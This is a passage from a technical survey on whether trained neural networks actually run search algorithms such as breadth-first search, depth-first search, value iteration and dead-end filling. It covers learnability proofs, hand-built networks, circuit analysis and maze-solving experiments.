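It is not obvious that training would lead to a superposition. The examples usually show one shortest path, so a network might be expected to learn to follow one branch. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, analysed this question by reducing the second layer to a single trainable number, μ. It sets how strongly a thought attends to edges whose source it contains. If λᵥ is the weight of node v in the current thought (zero if v is absent), its weight in the next one is

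βᵥ = λᵥ + μ · Σ λᵤ, summed over all nodes u with an edge to v

Any positive μ therefore adds exactly the nodes one step further on. During training, μ changes at a rate proportional to d* − g(μ), where d* is the number of edges that lead from nodes in the current thought to the next node on the demonstrated path. The term g(μ) is the average of the same count over all nodes, weighted by the probability the network currently gives each node. Training stops changing μ when d* equals g(μ).

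The nine-cell maze with the wall between E and H opened shows why they can become equal. Suppose all passages are one-way and lead away from A. After two thoughts the network holds A, B, C, D, E and G with equal weights, and the demonstrated path to I continues to F. F has one incoming edge, from E, while H has two, from E and G. Raising μ therefore increases H's score twice as much as F's, and beyond some point this makes F less probable. If this were the only training step, with the node labels shuffled, the formula would give a final μ of about 1.12. H would then have twice F's weight, but both would remain in the thought. If the demonstrated path went through H instead, μ would grow without limit.

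In general, μ stays bounded if the next node on the path has fewer incoming edges from the current thought than some other node does. When training rewards every node that BFS would have reached, μ always grows without limit. Zhu and colleagues argue that a bounded μ balances exploration against commitment, since a very large μ would concentrate the network's predictions on nodes with many incoming edges. Under their simplified update, though, any positive μ keeps every reached node in the thought, so the bound affects only the nodes' relative weights.

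They also trained an ordinary two-layer transformer, which reached 96.2% accuracy. The gap in attention scores between frontier edges and other edges, measured as the model generated its first thought, levelled off at around 60 after about 125 passes through the data. With a version of the BFS reward, the gap kept rising, as the theorem predicts.

The proof relies on a curriculum that adds one thought at a time and supplies the correct next node at each stage. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a method that supervises only the final answer and makes the graph problems gradually harder, so the theorem does not cover that method.

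### Tree paths and depth-first search

The simplest learnability result concerns trees. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* that a one-layer transformer can learn to write the path from a goal to the root with one attention head. The head finds the edge whose child is the current node, and the network writes down the parent. Writing the path from root to goal is harder because a node may have several children, so the training examples show the path from goal to root first and then its reversal. One head learns to pick the next node, while another detects the root and switches direction. (Other researchers found that a deeper trained transformer worked backwards from the goal internally, without writing down the steps.) The learned rule also works on trees of other shapes. But the theorem is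 more about tracing a path than searching for one, because each node in a tree has only one parent and the network never has to choose between branches or back up.

Ma and Sojoudi study directed graphs, where a search can meet dead ends and loops. In their construction, the first layer copies each edge's source onto its target, and the second layer has a forward head and a backtracking head. The forward head adds points to every neighbour of the current node and cancels them for nodes already in the written record. The backtracking head adds fewer points to the node from which the search first reached the current node.

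Suppose DFS in the original maze has written A, D, G, H, G, D. The neighbours of D are A, E and G, and the forward head cancels A and G because they are already in the record, which leaves E. The backtracking head uses the moves into and out of D. The move to G and the return from G cancel, which leaves A. The forward head gives E a higher score than the backtracking head gives A, so the network moves to E. Earlier, at H, the only neighbour was already in the record, so the forward head had no candidate and the network moved to G, the backtracking head's choice.

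A single layer must be much larger to do this. Ma and Sojoudi measure a layer's size as the number of heads times the width times the bits of precision. For dense graphs with N nodes, one layer needs a size at least proportional to N², while two layers need only about N log N. In a one-layer network, the token for an edge's target does not encode the edge's source, so attention cannot pick out the right target directly.

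More layers allow the search to look ahead. With k layers, where k is at least 3, the network can check whether an unvisited neighbour leads to the goal within 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps of the current node, which is three steps for four layers and 129 for ten. At D in the original maze, a four-layer network would find the goal three steps away through E and avoid the detour to G and H. It might not find a shortest path, since it checks only whether the goal is within range. The look-ahead doubles the distance covered at each layer, so this network combines DFS with something close to repeated doubling. A test for either algorithm alone would miss part of what the network does.

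Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training can produce the two-head mechanism. All their training examples have the same shape, a short chain leading to a hub with several dead ends, with the node labels shuffled, but the trained network generalises to every directed graph with the same number of nodes. Its forward score grows twice as fast as its backtracking score on a logarithmic scale of training time, so it learns to prefer an unvisited neighbour to backtracking. The result depends on the starting weights. If all the trainable entries start equal, then under one common convention for the gradient the backtracking head never becomes active.

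In these theorems, the training data include the correct moves. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead studies an agent that is rewarded only for reaching the goal. The agent explores a hidden tree in which every internal node has k children, and it observes only its current node and whether that node is internal, a wrong leaf or the goal. One attention head records which children the agent has already tried at the current node and lowers their scores. The other raises the score for going up at a wrong leaf and lowers it at internal nodes. Once the agent has tried every child of an internal node, the children's scores are so low that going up still has the highest score.

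Training begins on trees of depth 1, where the agent learns to leave a wrong leaf and not to repeat a choice. After this stage, its success rate on trees of depth l is at most on the order of 1/kˡ⁻¹, because it has not learned to leave an internal node whose children have all failed. It learns this from training on depth-2 trees, and then almost always succeeds on deeper trees. If all branches are equally likely to contain the goal, it picks among untried children at random. If some are more likely, the best policy under a reward that shrinks with time is a ranked DFS, which tries those branches first.

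In this environment, an episode ends in failure if the agent repeats an action at the same node. The agent therefore can't re-enter a branch it has left and must finish each branch before leaving, which rules out BFS. Learning DFS here isn't evidence that reinforcement learning tends to produce DFS rather than BFS.

### From a theorem to a trained network

Each learnability proof simplifies the network or the training, and most do both.

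| Theorem | Training problems | Simplifications | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition (Zhu and colleagues) | One directed graph with shuffled labels | First layer already copies edges; linear attention; one trainable number | Next node on a shortest path, one more thought per stage |
| Tree paths (Yang and colleagues) | Perfect binary trees of one depth | One layer; only the attention-matching weights are trainable | Every step of the correct output |
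| DFS on graphs (Ma and Sojoudi) | One graph shape with shuffled labels | First layer fixed; linear attention in the second; special starting weights | Next move in a DFS |
| DFS in hidden trees (Yang and colleagues) | Perfect trees of depth 1, then 2 | Most attention weights set to zero; only one matrix trained at depth 2 | Reward at the goal |

All four also assume or use an encoding in which the vectors for different nodes are at right angles. A network that met every condition listed in a row would learn the procedure stated there. In practice, all of a network's layers are trained together on more varied data, so the theorem does not show what such a network has learned.

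*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine which nodes are connected in any graph of diameter up to 3ᴸ, so two layers should handle routes of up to nine steps. The method resembles repeated doubling, but each layer triples the distance because attention multiplies together three copies of the information it holds. The paper also shows that a network can depart far from this solution, even though the solution provably exists.

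Ye and colleagues then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes. The networks got almost every graph of the same kind completely right, but almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, although no route in a chain was longer than nine steps. The researchers traced the failure to a shortcut, which predicts that two nodes are connected if both have many edges. They explained its origin by analyzing the simplified model, which assumes non-negative weights that treat all nodes alike. If too many training graphs contain routes beyond the network's range, training strengthens the shortcut because the proper algorithm cannot account for those connections. When they removed graphs with a diameter above nine from the training data, the same kind of network learned to handle the chains.

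An expressiveness theorem is equally true of the networks that failed and those that succeeded, so it isn't evidence that a particular network runs the algorithm, even alongside near-perfect accuracy on familiar graphs. But it gives researchers specific predictions to test. If a trained network uses the superposition construction, its thoughts should match the vectors of reached nodes much better than those of unreached ones, and its second layer should attend to edges that leave reached nodes. If it uses Ma and Sojoudi's DFS mechanism, removing the backtracking head should leave it able to move forward but unable to escape dead ends. A failed prediction would be evidence against that mechanism but not against the algorithm, since other weights can carry out the same search.

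## Networks designed or supervised to run value iteration and breadth-first search

Researchers who want a network to run a particular algorithm can set its weights by hand, give it a structure that resembles the algorithm's update, or train it on the algorithm's intermediate steps. Only the first method guarantees that the network runs the algorithm. The other two rely on training to set the weights, and the trained network may run a different procedure.

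### Value iteration as a convolution

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, designed a recurrent convolutional network whose update has the same form as a sweep of value iteration. For each cell s of a grid it computes

Q(a,s) = Σ [ Wᴿ(a,δ) · R(s+δ) + Wⱽ(a,δ) · V(s+δ) ], summed over the cell itself and its eight neighbours

V_new(s) = maxₐ Q(a,s)

Here δ is the offset of a neighbouring cell and a is the channel number, with each channel representing one action. The convolution computes the expected value of each action. If a move to the right succeeds 70% of the time and γ is 0.9, the filter Wⱽ for that move should have a weight of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 on the right-hand neighbour and the remaining 0.27 on the cells where the agent might end up instead. Taking the maximum over channels then gives the value of the best action. After K sweeps, an output layer reads the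 Q values at the agent's position and selects a move.

The network learns the rewards and filters from examples of shortest paths, and training checks only its moves. On new 28 × 28 grids with random obstacles, it reached the goal in 97% of cases, against 74% and 77% for two ordinary convolutional networks. The second convolutional network chose the wrong move slightly less often than this network did (9% against 11%), so accuracy on single moves would have ranked it higher even though it reached the goal less often.

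Tamar and colleagues plotted the trained network's reward and value maps. The reward was strongly positive at the goal, strongly negative at obstacles and slightly negative elsewhere, and the value rose towards the goal along routes around the obstacles. This looks like value iteration on a maze where the agent can enter walls but receives a large negative reward for doing so. In the textbook version, a move into a wall fails. The network cannot represent this because a convolution applies the same filters everywhere, so the transition probabilities cannot vary from place to place, as *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out.

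The penalty for entering a wall must be large enough to stop the network from planning a path through it. Suppose the goal is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.5. Walking through one wall to the goal is then worth −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4, more than a ten-step detour, which is worth 0.9⁹ = 0.387. The network would therefore try to walk through the wall. Any penalty of 0.9 or more prevents this and leaves every open cell with its ordinary value. *Capability Iteration Network for Robot Path Planning* (2021) later removed the need for a penalty by letting the transition probabilities depend on the cell, as they do in the textbook equation.

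Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018), in *Gated Path Planning Networks*, tested whether resembling value iteration helps. They replaced the maximum with an LSTM, a standard recurrent unit that learns how much of its old state to keep, and gave each maze cell a hidden vector instead of a single value. On 15 × 15 mazes with four directions of movement, the new network found a shortest path from 99.2% of cells, against 93.9% for the best value iteration network. The gap was wider with 10,000 training mazes (97.8% against 90.3%) than with 100,000 (99.9% against 97.3%), although they had expected the older design to do relatively well with little training data because more of the algorithm was built in.

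With filters eleven cells wide, the gated network reached 93.0% in five iterations, about as good as the older network's best result, which took twenty. A network that finds long paths in five iterations can't be running value iteration with one move per sweep.

These results show that a network can find paths very well without the maximum or a single value per cell, but a trained value iteration network may still use both. Lee and colleagues attribute the older design's weaker performance mostly to unstable training, which could hold back a network even if the algorithm suited the task perfectly. Still, if a network without value iteration's main operation performs better, a value iteration network's good performance is weak evidence that it runs value iteration.

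### Breadth-first search with hand-set weights

A neural cellular automaton is a recurrent convolutional network with a single layer. In *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata*, Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023) set the weights of one by hand so that it runs breadth-first search from the start and the goal at once. One channel marks the cells flooded from the start, and another marks those flooded from the goal. An open cell floods one step after any of its neighbours does. A third channel, the age, counts how long each cell has been flooded.

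In the nine-cell maze, the two floods meet at E after two steps. By then, A has age 2 and D has age 1 on one side, I has age 2 and F has age 1 on the other, and E has age 0. The path begins where the floods meet. A cell joins it if it is exactly one step older than a neighbour already on the path, so D and F join next, followed by A and I. G is next to D but younger, so it stays off the path, and B stays off for the same reason. If there are several shortest paths, the network marks them all.

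This network has the strongest grade of match because anyone can check its rule in the weights. DFS was much harder to build by hand in the same framework. BFS needs only information from neighbouring cells, but DFS backtracks to the last untried choice, which may be far from the current cell, so Earle and colleagues had to add an operation that compares all cells at once.

Earle and colleagues then trained automata of this type from scratch, borrowing features of the hand-built network such as using the same weights at every step. One version with 48 hidden channels reproduced the whole shortest path in 96.9% of new 16 × 16 mazes. Its design would have allowed something close to the hand-built search, but the activity in the trained networks looked different. It spread from both the start and the goal, fading with distance, then strengthened in the cells between them and gradually weakened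 elsewhere. They concluded that the trained networks were not directly running the hand-coded procedure. Because they based this on watching the activations, the evidence against a close copy of their BFS is clearer than the evidence for what the networks do instead.

### A ten-connection circuit for shortest paths

Graph networks can have an even closer fit to the algorithm. The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds shortest distances from a source by repeating

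d_new(v) = min [ d(u) + w(u,v) ], taken over v itself and all its neighbours u

where w(u,v) is the length of the edge and a node's distance to itself is zero. This is value iteration with costs in place of rewards, no discounting and moves that always succeed. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, studied a two-layer graph network in which each node takes the minimum over its incoming messages, so training only has to find the addition. The training graphs had at most six nodes, and a penalty on the weights pushed unnecessary ones towards zero. An earlier proof had shown that a network of this kind must implement Bellman-Ford if it gets the combined error and penalty low enough, but not that ordinary training gets there.

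To find out what the network had learned, He and colleagues looked for the connections that most affected its output. Removing the 18,240 connections one at a time would take a separate run for each, so their method estimates the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part. It then joins the highest-scoring connections into complete routes from input to output. The result was a circuit of ten connections, the minimum that the theory predicts. On graphs of up to 200 nodes, the circuit alone had an error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Removing the circuit from the network raised the error to about 21,871.

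The network already did well on the large graphs after 1,000 passes through the data, when its circuit still had 73 connections. The circuit shrank to 31 connections by pass 2,000 and to ten by pass 3,000. Training from four other random starting points produced circuits that computed the same function with different neurons. Comparing the trained networks neuron by neuron would therefore have shown differences even though the algorithm was the same.

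The second experiment added a BFS task, in which the network also had to say which nodes the source could reach within two steps. It got every test case right. But its circuit had only eleven connections and was almost identical to the one for Bellman-Ford. The output for reachability was

score = −0.2927 × (the neuron that holds the distance) + 2.6463

The score is positive when the distance neuron is below about 9. Every node except the source starts with a distance of 1,000, so nodes the search has not reached stay far above that threshold. From all five starting points, the network learned one search and computed the second answer from its distances. This works as long as real distances stay small. If the edges were long enough, a reachable node's distance would exceed the threshold and its score would be wrong. BFS could not make this error because it ignores edge lengths.

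### Hints

Supervising every step should make such shortcuts harder to learn. The CLRS benchmark, which covers 30 algorithms from a standard textbook, provides each algorithm's intermediate states as training targets, called hints. In SALSA-CLRS, a version for larger and sparser graphs, the hint for BFS is the visited set after each step. Training penalises the network at each step for every node it wrongly includes or leaves out.

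Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* that a network can, in principle, learn to execute BFS, DFS and Bellman-Ford exactly by learning them step by step, with probability as close to one as desired. The training data list the local instructions that a node may have to carry out, so the data do not depend on a particular sample of graphs. After every round, the network converts its state back into zeros and ones, which stops small errors from building up. The proof requires a limit on the number of neighbours per node and uses an average over many infinitely wide networks.

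An ordinary network trained on hints learns only from sample runs, and it passes its own hidden state from step to step. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, show how this can go wrong. They trained a recurrent graph network on 6,000 graphs with at most 16 nodes, and BFS finishes within five steps on 99% of them. They tested it on much deeper graphs, each a chain of 64 tightly connected groups of 16 nodes.

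One trained network followed BFS exactly until step 16, when it began marking nodes as reached before the search had arrived at them. By step 17 it had marked all 1,024 nodes. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call this a premature flood. It occurred in 6 of 23 training runs, even though all six networks reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs. Every node in these graphs is reachable, so the final set is correct, and checking it alone would not reveal the error. But the order in which the search reaches nodes is lost, and with it much of the information about which node the search came from.

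The error came from the hidden state. When the researchers reset it to zero every four steps and kept the record of reached nodes, five of the six networks followed BFS to the end. The sixth flooded by step five, so the reset came too late or did too little. BFS needs only that record and the graph, so the reset removed nothing that the algorithm uses. The networks had learned something beyond BFS, and the hints never penalised it because the training searches ended before it caused errors.

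By a criterion fixed in advance, none of the six networks counted steps, although the rule "declare everything after a while" fits the training data, where nearly every node has been reached after five steps. The researchers tested for counting with an input that gave each node's number of neighbours, which was unusually high in the deep graphs. They held this input at a typical value for the first 32 steps and then restored the true value. A network that counted steps should have flooded at step 33, and one whose state drifted only while the input was high should have flooded at step 48. One network flooded at step 40. By the same criterion, three networks drifted and three fell between drifting and counting. The drift even affected nodes too far from the source for any signal from it to have reached them.

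Holding the neighbour input at a typical value throughout made all 23 networks exact, as did adding 200 dense graphs to the training data. These remedies may not work for other designs. Some of the benchmark's own networks, which have no such input, also flooded, in 3 of 7 well-fitted runs for one type and 1 of 10 for another. They began flooding at nearly the same step on sparse mazes as on dense graphs, which looks more like counting, although nobody probed their hidden states.

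The way a node combines its neighbours' states also mattered. With averages and no neighbour input, all 23 runs were exact on the deep graphs. Replacing the averages with sums made 15 of 23 fail. BFS only checks whether at least one neighbour has been reached, which a maximum computes directly, while a sum grows with the number of neighbours.

### A maze model that sums over neighbours

In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) trained a model that solves puzzles by lowering an energy, a score that is low for good solutions. For mazes with a single path, the model had 18 learned parameters and solved all 1,000 test mazes by dead-end filling. It solved none of the mazes in a second set, which contained loops.

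To handle loops, Hoover and colleagues added one hidden number z for each open cell, with the update

zᵢ ← ( Σ zⱼ + 1 if i is the goal ) / m, summed over the open neighbours j of cell i

The learned number m is always above 4, the largest possible number of neighbours, which guarantees that the values settle. The values are highest near the goal and fall with distance. A second stage uses them to prune the maze down to a path. The network has 29 learned numbers in total, and after each of three training runs it solved 999 of the 1,000 test mazes.

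The update resembles value iteration with a discount of 1/m, but it adds the neighbours' values instead of taking the largest. The table shows the difference for a corridor of three cells, G–a–b, with the goal at G and m = 5. The version that takes the maximum treats the goal's input of 1 as the value of one more neighbour.

| Update | Sum: G | Sum: a | Sum: b | Maximum: G | Maximum: a | Maximum: b |
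|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.208 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.208 | 0.0432 | 0.008 | no change | | |
| Final | 0.2087 | 0.0435 | 0.0087 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 |

Both versions reach a on the second update and b on the third, so only the values can distinguish them. With the maximum, each cell's value is exactly a fifth of the previous cell's, and the values stop changing once the search has passed. With the sum, activity also flows back from b to a and from a to G. In effect, z adds up contributions from every possible walk to the goal, including those that go back and forth, while value iteration keeps only the best walk. A walk of k steps contributes 1/mᵏ⁺¹ to the sum.

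Walling off the dead end b would therefore be a simple way to test whether a network uses the maximum or the sum. With the maximum, the value of a stays at 0.04. With the sum, it falls from 0.0435 to 0.0417, although the distance from a to the goal has not changed. The same test could help to interpret value-like activations in networks not designed to plan this way, such as those trained on Sokoban.

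In open spaces, the two rules can lead to different routes. An empty area of five by five cells has 70 eight-step routes between opposite corners. When m is 5, these contribute 70/5⁹ in total, 2.8 times the 1/5⁷ contributed by a single six-step route. A model that moved towards the larger sum could therefore take the longer route, while value iteration would choose the shorter one. Counting only these routes, the six-step route contributes more once m exceeds about 8.4.

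## Maze networks whose answers and errors resemble dead-end filling

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent convolutional networks on small mazes and their solutions, without hints about which steps to take. They then let the networks run for more steps on larger mazes, and the networks improved with the extra steps. A person or an algorithm that can solve small mazes can solve larger ones by using the same technique for longer, so this result raised the question of whether the networks had learned an algorithm.

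The training mazes give few clues about which algorithm that might be. As Schwarzschild (2023), in *Deep Thinking Systems*, explains, a program chooses passages that connect every cell of a grid without forming a loop, picks a start and a goal, and draws the result as an image. The network has to colour the route white and everything else black. The program finds the correct routes with BFS, but on mazes without loops DFS or dead-end filling would have given the same pictures. (The sizes count walls as well as cells, so a 9 × 9 maze has a 5 × 5 grid of cells with passages or walls between them.)

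### From 9 × 9 to 801 × 801

The first networks of this kind got worse if they ran for too long. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, made two changes to prevent this. The first, which they call recall, feeds the image of the maze back in at every iteration, so the network always has access to it. The second is a training method that runs the network for a random number of iterations, then trains it to reach the solution from that point in a further random number of iterations. This discourages the network from counting iterations, which may have caused the failures of some networks trained on hints.

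The networks were trained on 9 × 9 mazes with at most 30 iterations. Those with both changes solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes, compared with 83% for those with recall alone, and networks without recall failed at that size. On 100 mazes of size 201 × 201, the success rate was 74%. Another 20 answers had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and no answer had more than seven wrong pixels. Bansal and colleagues also show a solved 801 × 801 maze, which took 20,000 iterations.

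That maze has almost 8,000 times the area of the training mazes, so memorised layouts could hardly explain the result. The network must have learned an update that works at any size, but both BFS and dead-end filling use such an update, so the result does not distinguish between them. The result also holds only for particular trained networks. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) reports that networks of this type, with or without recall, are unstable in training and especially on larger problems.

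### Watching the answer form

The network's last layers can turn its hidden state into a picture after any iteration, and the two algorithms would produce different sequences of pictures. In a BFS, activity should spread outward from the start, and the route should stand out only after the search reaches the goal. In dead-end filling, blind alleys should go dark gradually from their closed ends back to the junctions.

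A network built to Bansal and colleagues' design, trained on 9 × 9 mazes and run for 40 iterations on a 33 × 33 maze, appears to fill in dead ends. Dark areas begin at the dead ends and spread along the corridors, stopping at each junction until only one branch remains unmarked. If all the marked branches are dark, the junction goes dark too and the spread continues. tilmanr and colleagues report what seems to be the same process in a recurrent convolutional network trained on images of loop-free mazes.

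In the 33 × 33 pictures, bright marks also spread from the start and the goal, and a junction turns bright if a mark reaches it. Textbook dead-end filling records only which cells are still open, so at best the network runs a variant of it.

Dead-end filling would suit this kind of network because each cell needs information only from its neighbours. The number of rounds depends on how far the blind alleys extend, not on the length of the route. Training that rewards a correct answer after few iterations might therefore favour dead-end filling over BFS, which has to cover the whole distance to the goal and then trace the route back. This makes dead-end filling plausible but does not show that the network uses it, and the pictures come from observing a few runs.

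### Why shared errors count for more

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. They compared the answers of one of Bansal and colleagues' trained networks, which they call DT-Net, with those of dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes. Many of these mazes had loops, which were absent from DT-Net's training mazes.

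The following maze shows why the loops matter. S is the start and T is the goal.

```
S---a---b---T
    |
    c---d
    |   |
g---e---f
```

The route is S, a, b, T. Dead-end filling deletes g in the first round and then stops, because every cell on the loop has two open neighbours. It leaves the route plus c, d, e and f. If a wall between d and f broke the loop, dead-end filling would delete all five side cells in three rounds.

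| Procedure | Cells marked with the wall | Cells marked without the wall |
|---|---|---|
| BFS | S a b T | S a b T |
| DFS | S a b T | S a b T |
| Marking every route that visits no cell twice | S a b T | S a b T |
| Dead-end filling | S a b T | S a b T c d e f |

A correct answer matches all four procedures when the wall is in place, but without it, a network that marks the eight cells matches only dead-end filling. There are 512 ways to colour nine cells black or white, so a network that failed for an unrelated reason would be unlikely to produce exactly this pattern, let alone do the equivalent on thousands of mazes.

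The position of the loop also matters. In the nine-cell maze, the loop lay on the way to the goal, so marking every possible route would have marked the same seven cells as dead-end filling does. In the maze above, the loop is off to one side, so no route can enter it and return without visiting cell a twice.

DT-Net gave the same answer as dead-end filling on 98.8% of the mazes, counting both right and wrong answers. Agreement was nearly perfect across maze sizes and numbers of loops. Because DT-Net's accuracy dropped rapidly as loops became more common, much of this agreement must consist of shared errors. Running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations did not help on mazes with loops. This is also consistent with dead-end filling, which would have nothing left to delete, whereas a BFS that had run out of time would have improved. The energy-based maze model with 18 parameters failed on loops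 in the same way.

But the errors cannot show how the network reaches its answers. Any procedure that removes every dead-end branch and nothing else will leave the same cells, regardless of the order it works in or what else it tracks.

Knutson and colleagues ran the same comparison on PI-Net, an implicit network that another group had trained on the same 50,000 mazes. An implicit network tries to find a fixed point, a hidden state that its update leaves unchanged, and computes its answer from that state. PI-Net seldom matched dead-end filling exactly, especially on large mazes and those with many loops, but its pictures often looked like dead-end filling's with some stretches of white missing. The comparison requires every pixel to match, so it scores such an answer the same as a completely different one. PI-Net may therefore be closer to the algorithm than its score suggests.

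Some of PI-Net's errors may also come from the program that searches for the fixed point. When one of the program's settings was 40, apparently the original value, PI-Net failed on every 49 × 49 maze. Knutson and colleagues raised the setting to 1,000, which used more memory but made the network much more accurate. An error in a large maze could therefore come from a failed search, even if the learned update was sound.

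### A start with several neighbours

According to Knutson and colleagues, the start always had exactly one neighbour in the mazes that DT-Net trained on. Dead-end filling also works when the start has several neighbours. For example, if the start in the original nine-cell maze, without the loop, is moved from A to D, it has three neighbours (A, E and G). The algorithm deletes C and H in the first round, B and G in the second and A in the third, leaving the correct route of D, E, F and I.

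When Knutson and colleagues let the start have several neighbours, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72 for DT-Net and to 0.94 for PI-Net. Both networks did worse the more neighbours the start had, and running them for longer did not solve the problem.

Dead-end filling solves every loop-free maze, so DT-Net's 72% accuracy on these mazes is also its rate of agreement with dead-end filling. The 98.8% figure measures the same agreement on different problems. Knutson and colleagues therefore say that the network has "approximately" learned dead-end filling, and they restrict the claim to mazes in which the start is a dead end.

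The failure rate stayed about the same as the mazes grew. If the network made occasional mistakes anywhere along the route, it would fail more often on larger mazes, so the trouble probably begins near the start. The mistakes are often at the start cell or right next to it, although in some mazes large parts of the route are missing.

One possible explanation is that the network learned a shortcut. If the start has only one neighbour, that neighbour must be on the route (or be the goal), so a network could learn to mark it before any dead ends fill. At D, the shortcut would wrongly mark A and G as well as E. This is a guess, and it doesn't easily account for the missing stretches. Checking whether cells beside the start turn white in the first few iterations, before any signal from the nearest dead end could have reached them, would test it.

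Schwarzschild and Knutson and colleagues disagree about the training data. Schwarzschild writes that the program picks both endpoints at random, which would have given many training mazes a start with several neighbours. Knutson and colleagues' account fits the perfect score on one kind of start and the sharp fall on the other better.

### Adding loops to the training data

Every training maze had a single route, so finding the shortest path and filling dead ends gave the same answer. Knutson and colleagues suggest that the networks may learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data. If so, training on mazes with loops should make them more likely to learn a different algorithm.

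To test this, they trained new networks on 9 × 9 mazes in which each wall between two cells had a probability p of being opened. They used DT-Net's design, an implicit version called IT-Net, and an ordinary network with 30 fixed layers for comparison. Raising p from 0 to 0.01 greatly increased accuracy over the whole range of test mazes, particularly for DT-Net. Even at p = 0.01, about 15% of the mazes contain at least one loop, because a 5 × 5 grid without loops has 16 closed walls that could be opened.

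The jump looks like a switch to another algorithm, and Knutson (2025) interprets it that way in *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes*. He and his colleagues are more cautious in their joint paper. As p rose further, overall accuracy kept improving, but the networks became worse at mazes larger than those in training. The researchers found no clear pattern in which combinations of size and loops the networks could handle, except that performance declined with distance from the training data. The networks also gave less consistent kinds of answers, which the researchers could not match to any algorithm.

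A network that had learned BFS should have solved larger mazes given enough iterations, so the loss of this ability is evidence against a clean switch to BFS. The new networks could be running a real search that fails over long distances, or combining dead-end filling with local rules for choosing one side of a loop. In one maze, IT-Net marked a valid route of length 11 when the shortest had length 8. A DFS could return the longer route, but a completed BFS would return a shortest one.

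A network's design and training method, as well as its training data, can affect whether it learns dead-end filling, even if that is the simplest algorithm for mazes without loops. IT-Net and DT-Net were both trained on such mazes, where dead-end filling would have been enough, but IT-Net solved mazes with loops better than the other networks did.

### Hidden states that never settle

Knutson and colleagues say that DT-Net "emulates" dead-end filling, meaning that its outputs agree with the algorithm's. They distinguish this from the stronger claim that the network's successive hidden states match the algorithm's successive states, and cite some evidence for that claim from earlier work by Schwarzschild and others. Their own measurements show that comparing the states requires care.

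Once dead-end filling has finished, further rounds leave its state unchanged. Bansal and colleagues thought that their networks also settled into a fixed state, because the change from one iteration to the next appeared to approach zero. Knutson and colleagues ran DT-Net for 3,400 iterations on loop-free mazes and used topological data analysis to count the separate clusters and closed loops formed by the last 400 hidden states. The table gives the number of mazes out of 100 at each size.

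| Behaviour of DT-Net's hidden state | 9 × 9 | 19 × 19 | 29 × 29 | 39 × 39 | 49 × 49 | 59 × 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles at one point | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates between two points | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Alternates between two loops | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other shapes | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A maze network can answer correctly without its hidden state settling at a fixed point, and settling does not guarantee a correct answer. DT-Net solved all the mazes in the accuracy tests when it had 3,000 iterations, even though its hidden state usually did not settle. PI-Net's hidden state always settled, but the network failed on some of the large mazes.

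The cycles don't rule out dead-end filling, because the hidden state contains far more numbers than the picture it produces, and two different states can represent the same set of open cells. But to compare the network's steps with the algorithm's, a researcher has to translate each hidden state into open and deleted cells. A probe trained on even-numbered iterations might fail on odd-numbered ones, and a program that waits for the hidden state to stop changing would never finish. One iteration also doesn't have to correspond to one round of deletions, because each iteration applies five convolutional layers, enough for information to travel past more than one cell.

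Swapping hidden states between mazes is a more revealing test, and Bansal and colleagues had already done it for another purpose. They ran a network on one 13 × 13 maze, B, for 50 iterations, normally long enough for such a network to solve it. They then put its hidden state into a run on a different maze, A. Networks with recall recovered and solved A. This should not have happened if the hidden state were just dead-end filling's set of open cells. By the end of its run on B, the algorithm has closed every cell off B's route, including many that A's route needs, and it cannot reopen them.

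In another test, researchers moved the goal two steps closer to the start after the network had solved a maze. The network corrected its answer within a few iterations. Dead-end filling would do this easily, because the old end of the route becomes a dead end and the algorithm deletes it. Moving the goal into a deleted corridor would be a harder test, because the algorithm would again have to reopen cells.

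Some variants of dead-end filling could pass the swap test. In one such variant, each cell would keep a mark for each neighbour, recording whether the start or the goal lies beyond that neighbour, and would recompute these marks at every step from the maze and the marks next to it. A cell would stay white if it is the start or the goal, or if at least two of its marks are positive. In a loop-free maze, recomputing would correct wrong marks left over from maze B, first at the dead ends and then further in. In a maze with a loop, a positive mark would travel all the way round the loop and keep every cell in it white, so the variant would make the same errors as the textbook algorithm. It would also produce bright marks that spread from the start and the goal, as in the pictures of the 33 × 33 maze. A probe could test whether DT-Net uses such a variant by checking whether its hidden state at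 a junction records which branches lead to the start or the goal, and not only whether the junction is open.

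## Circuits reconstructed from transformers trained on graphs

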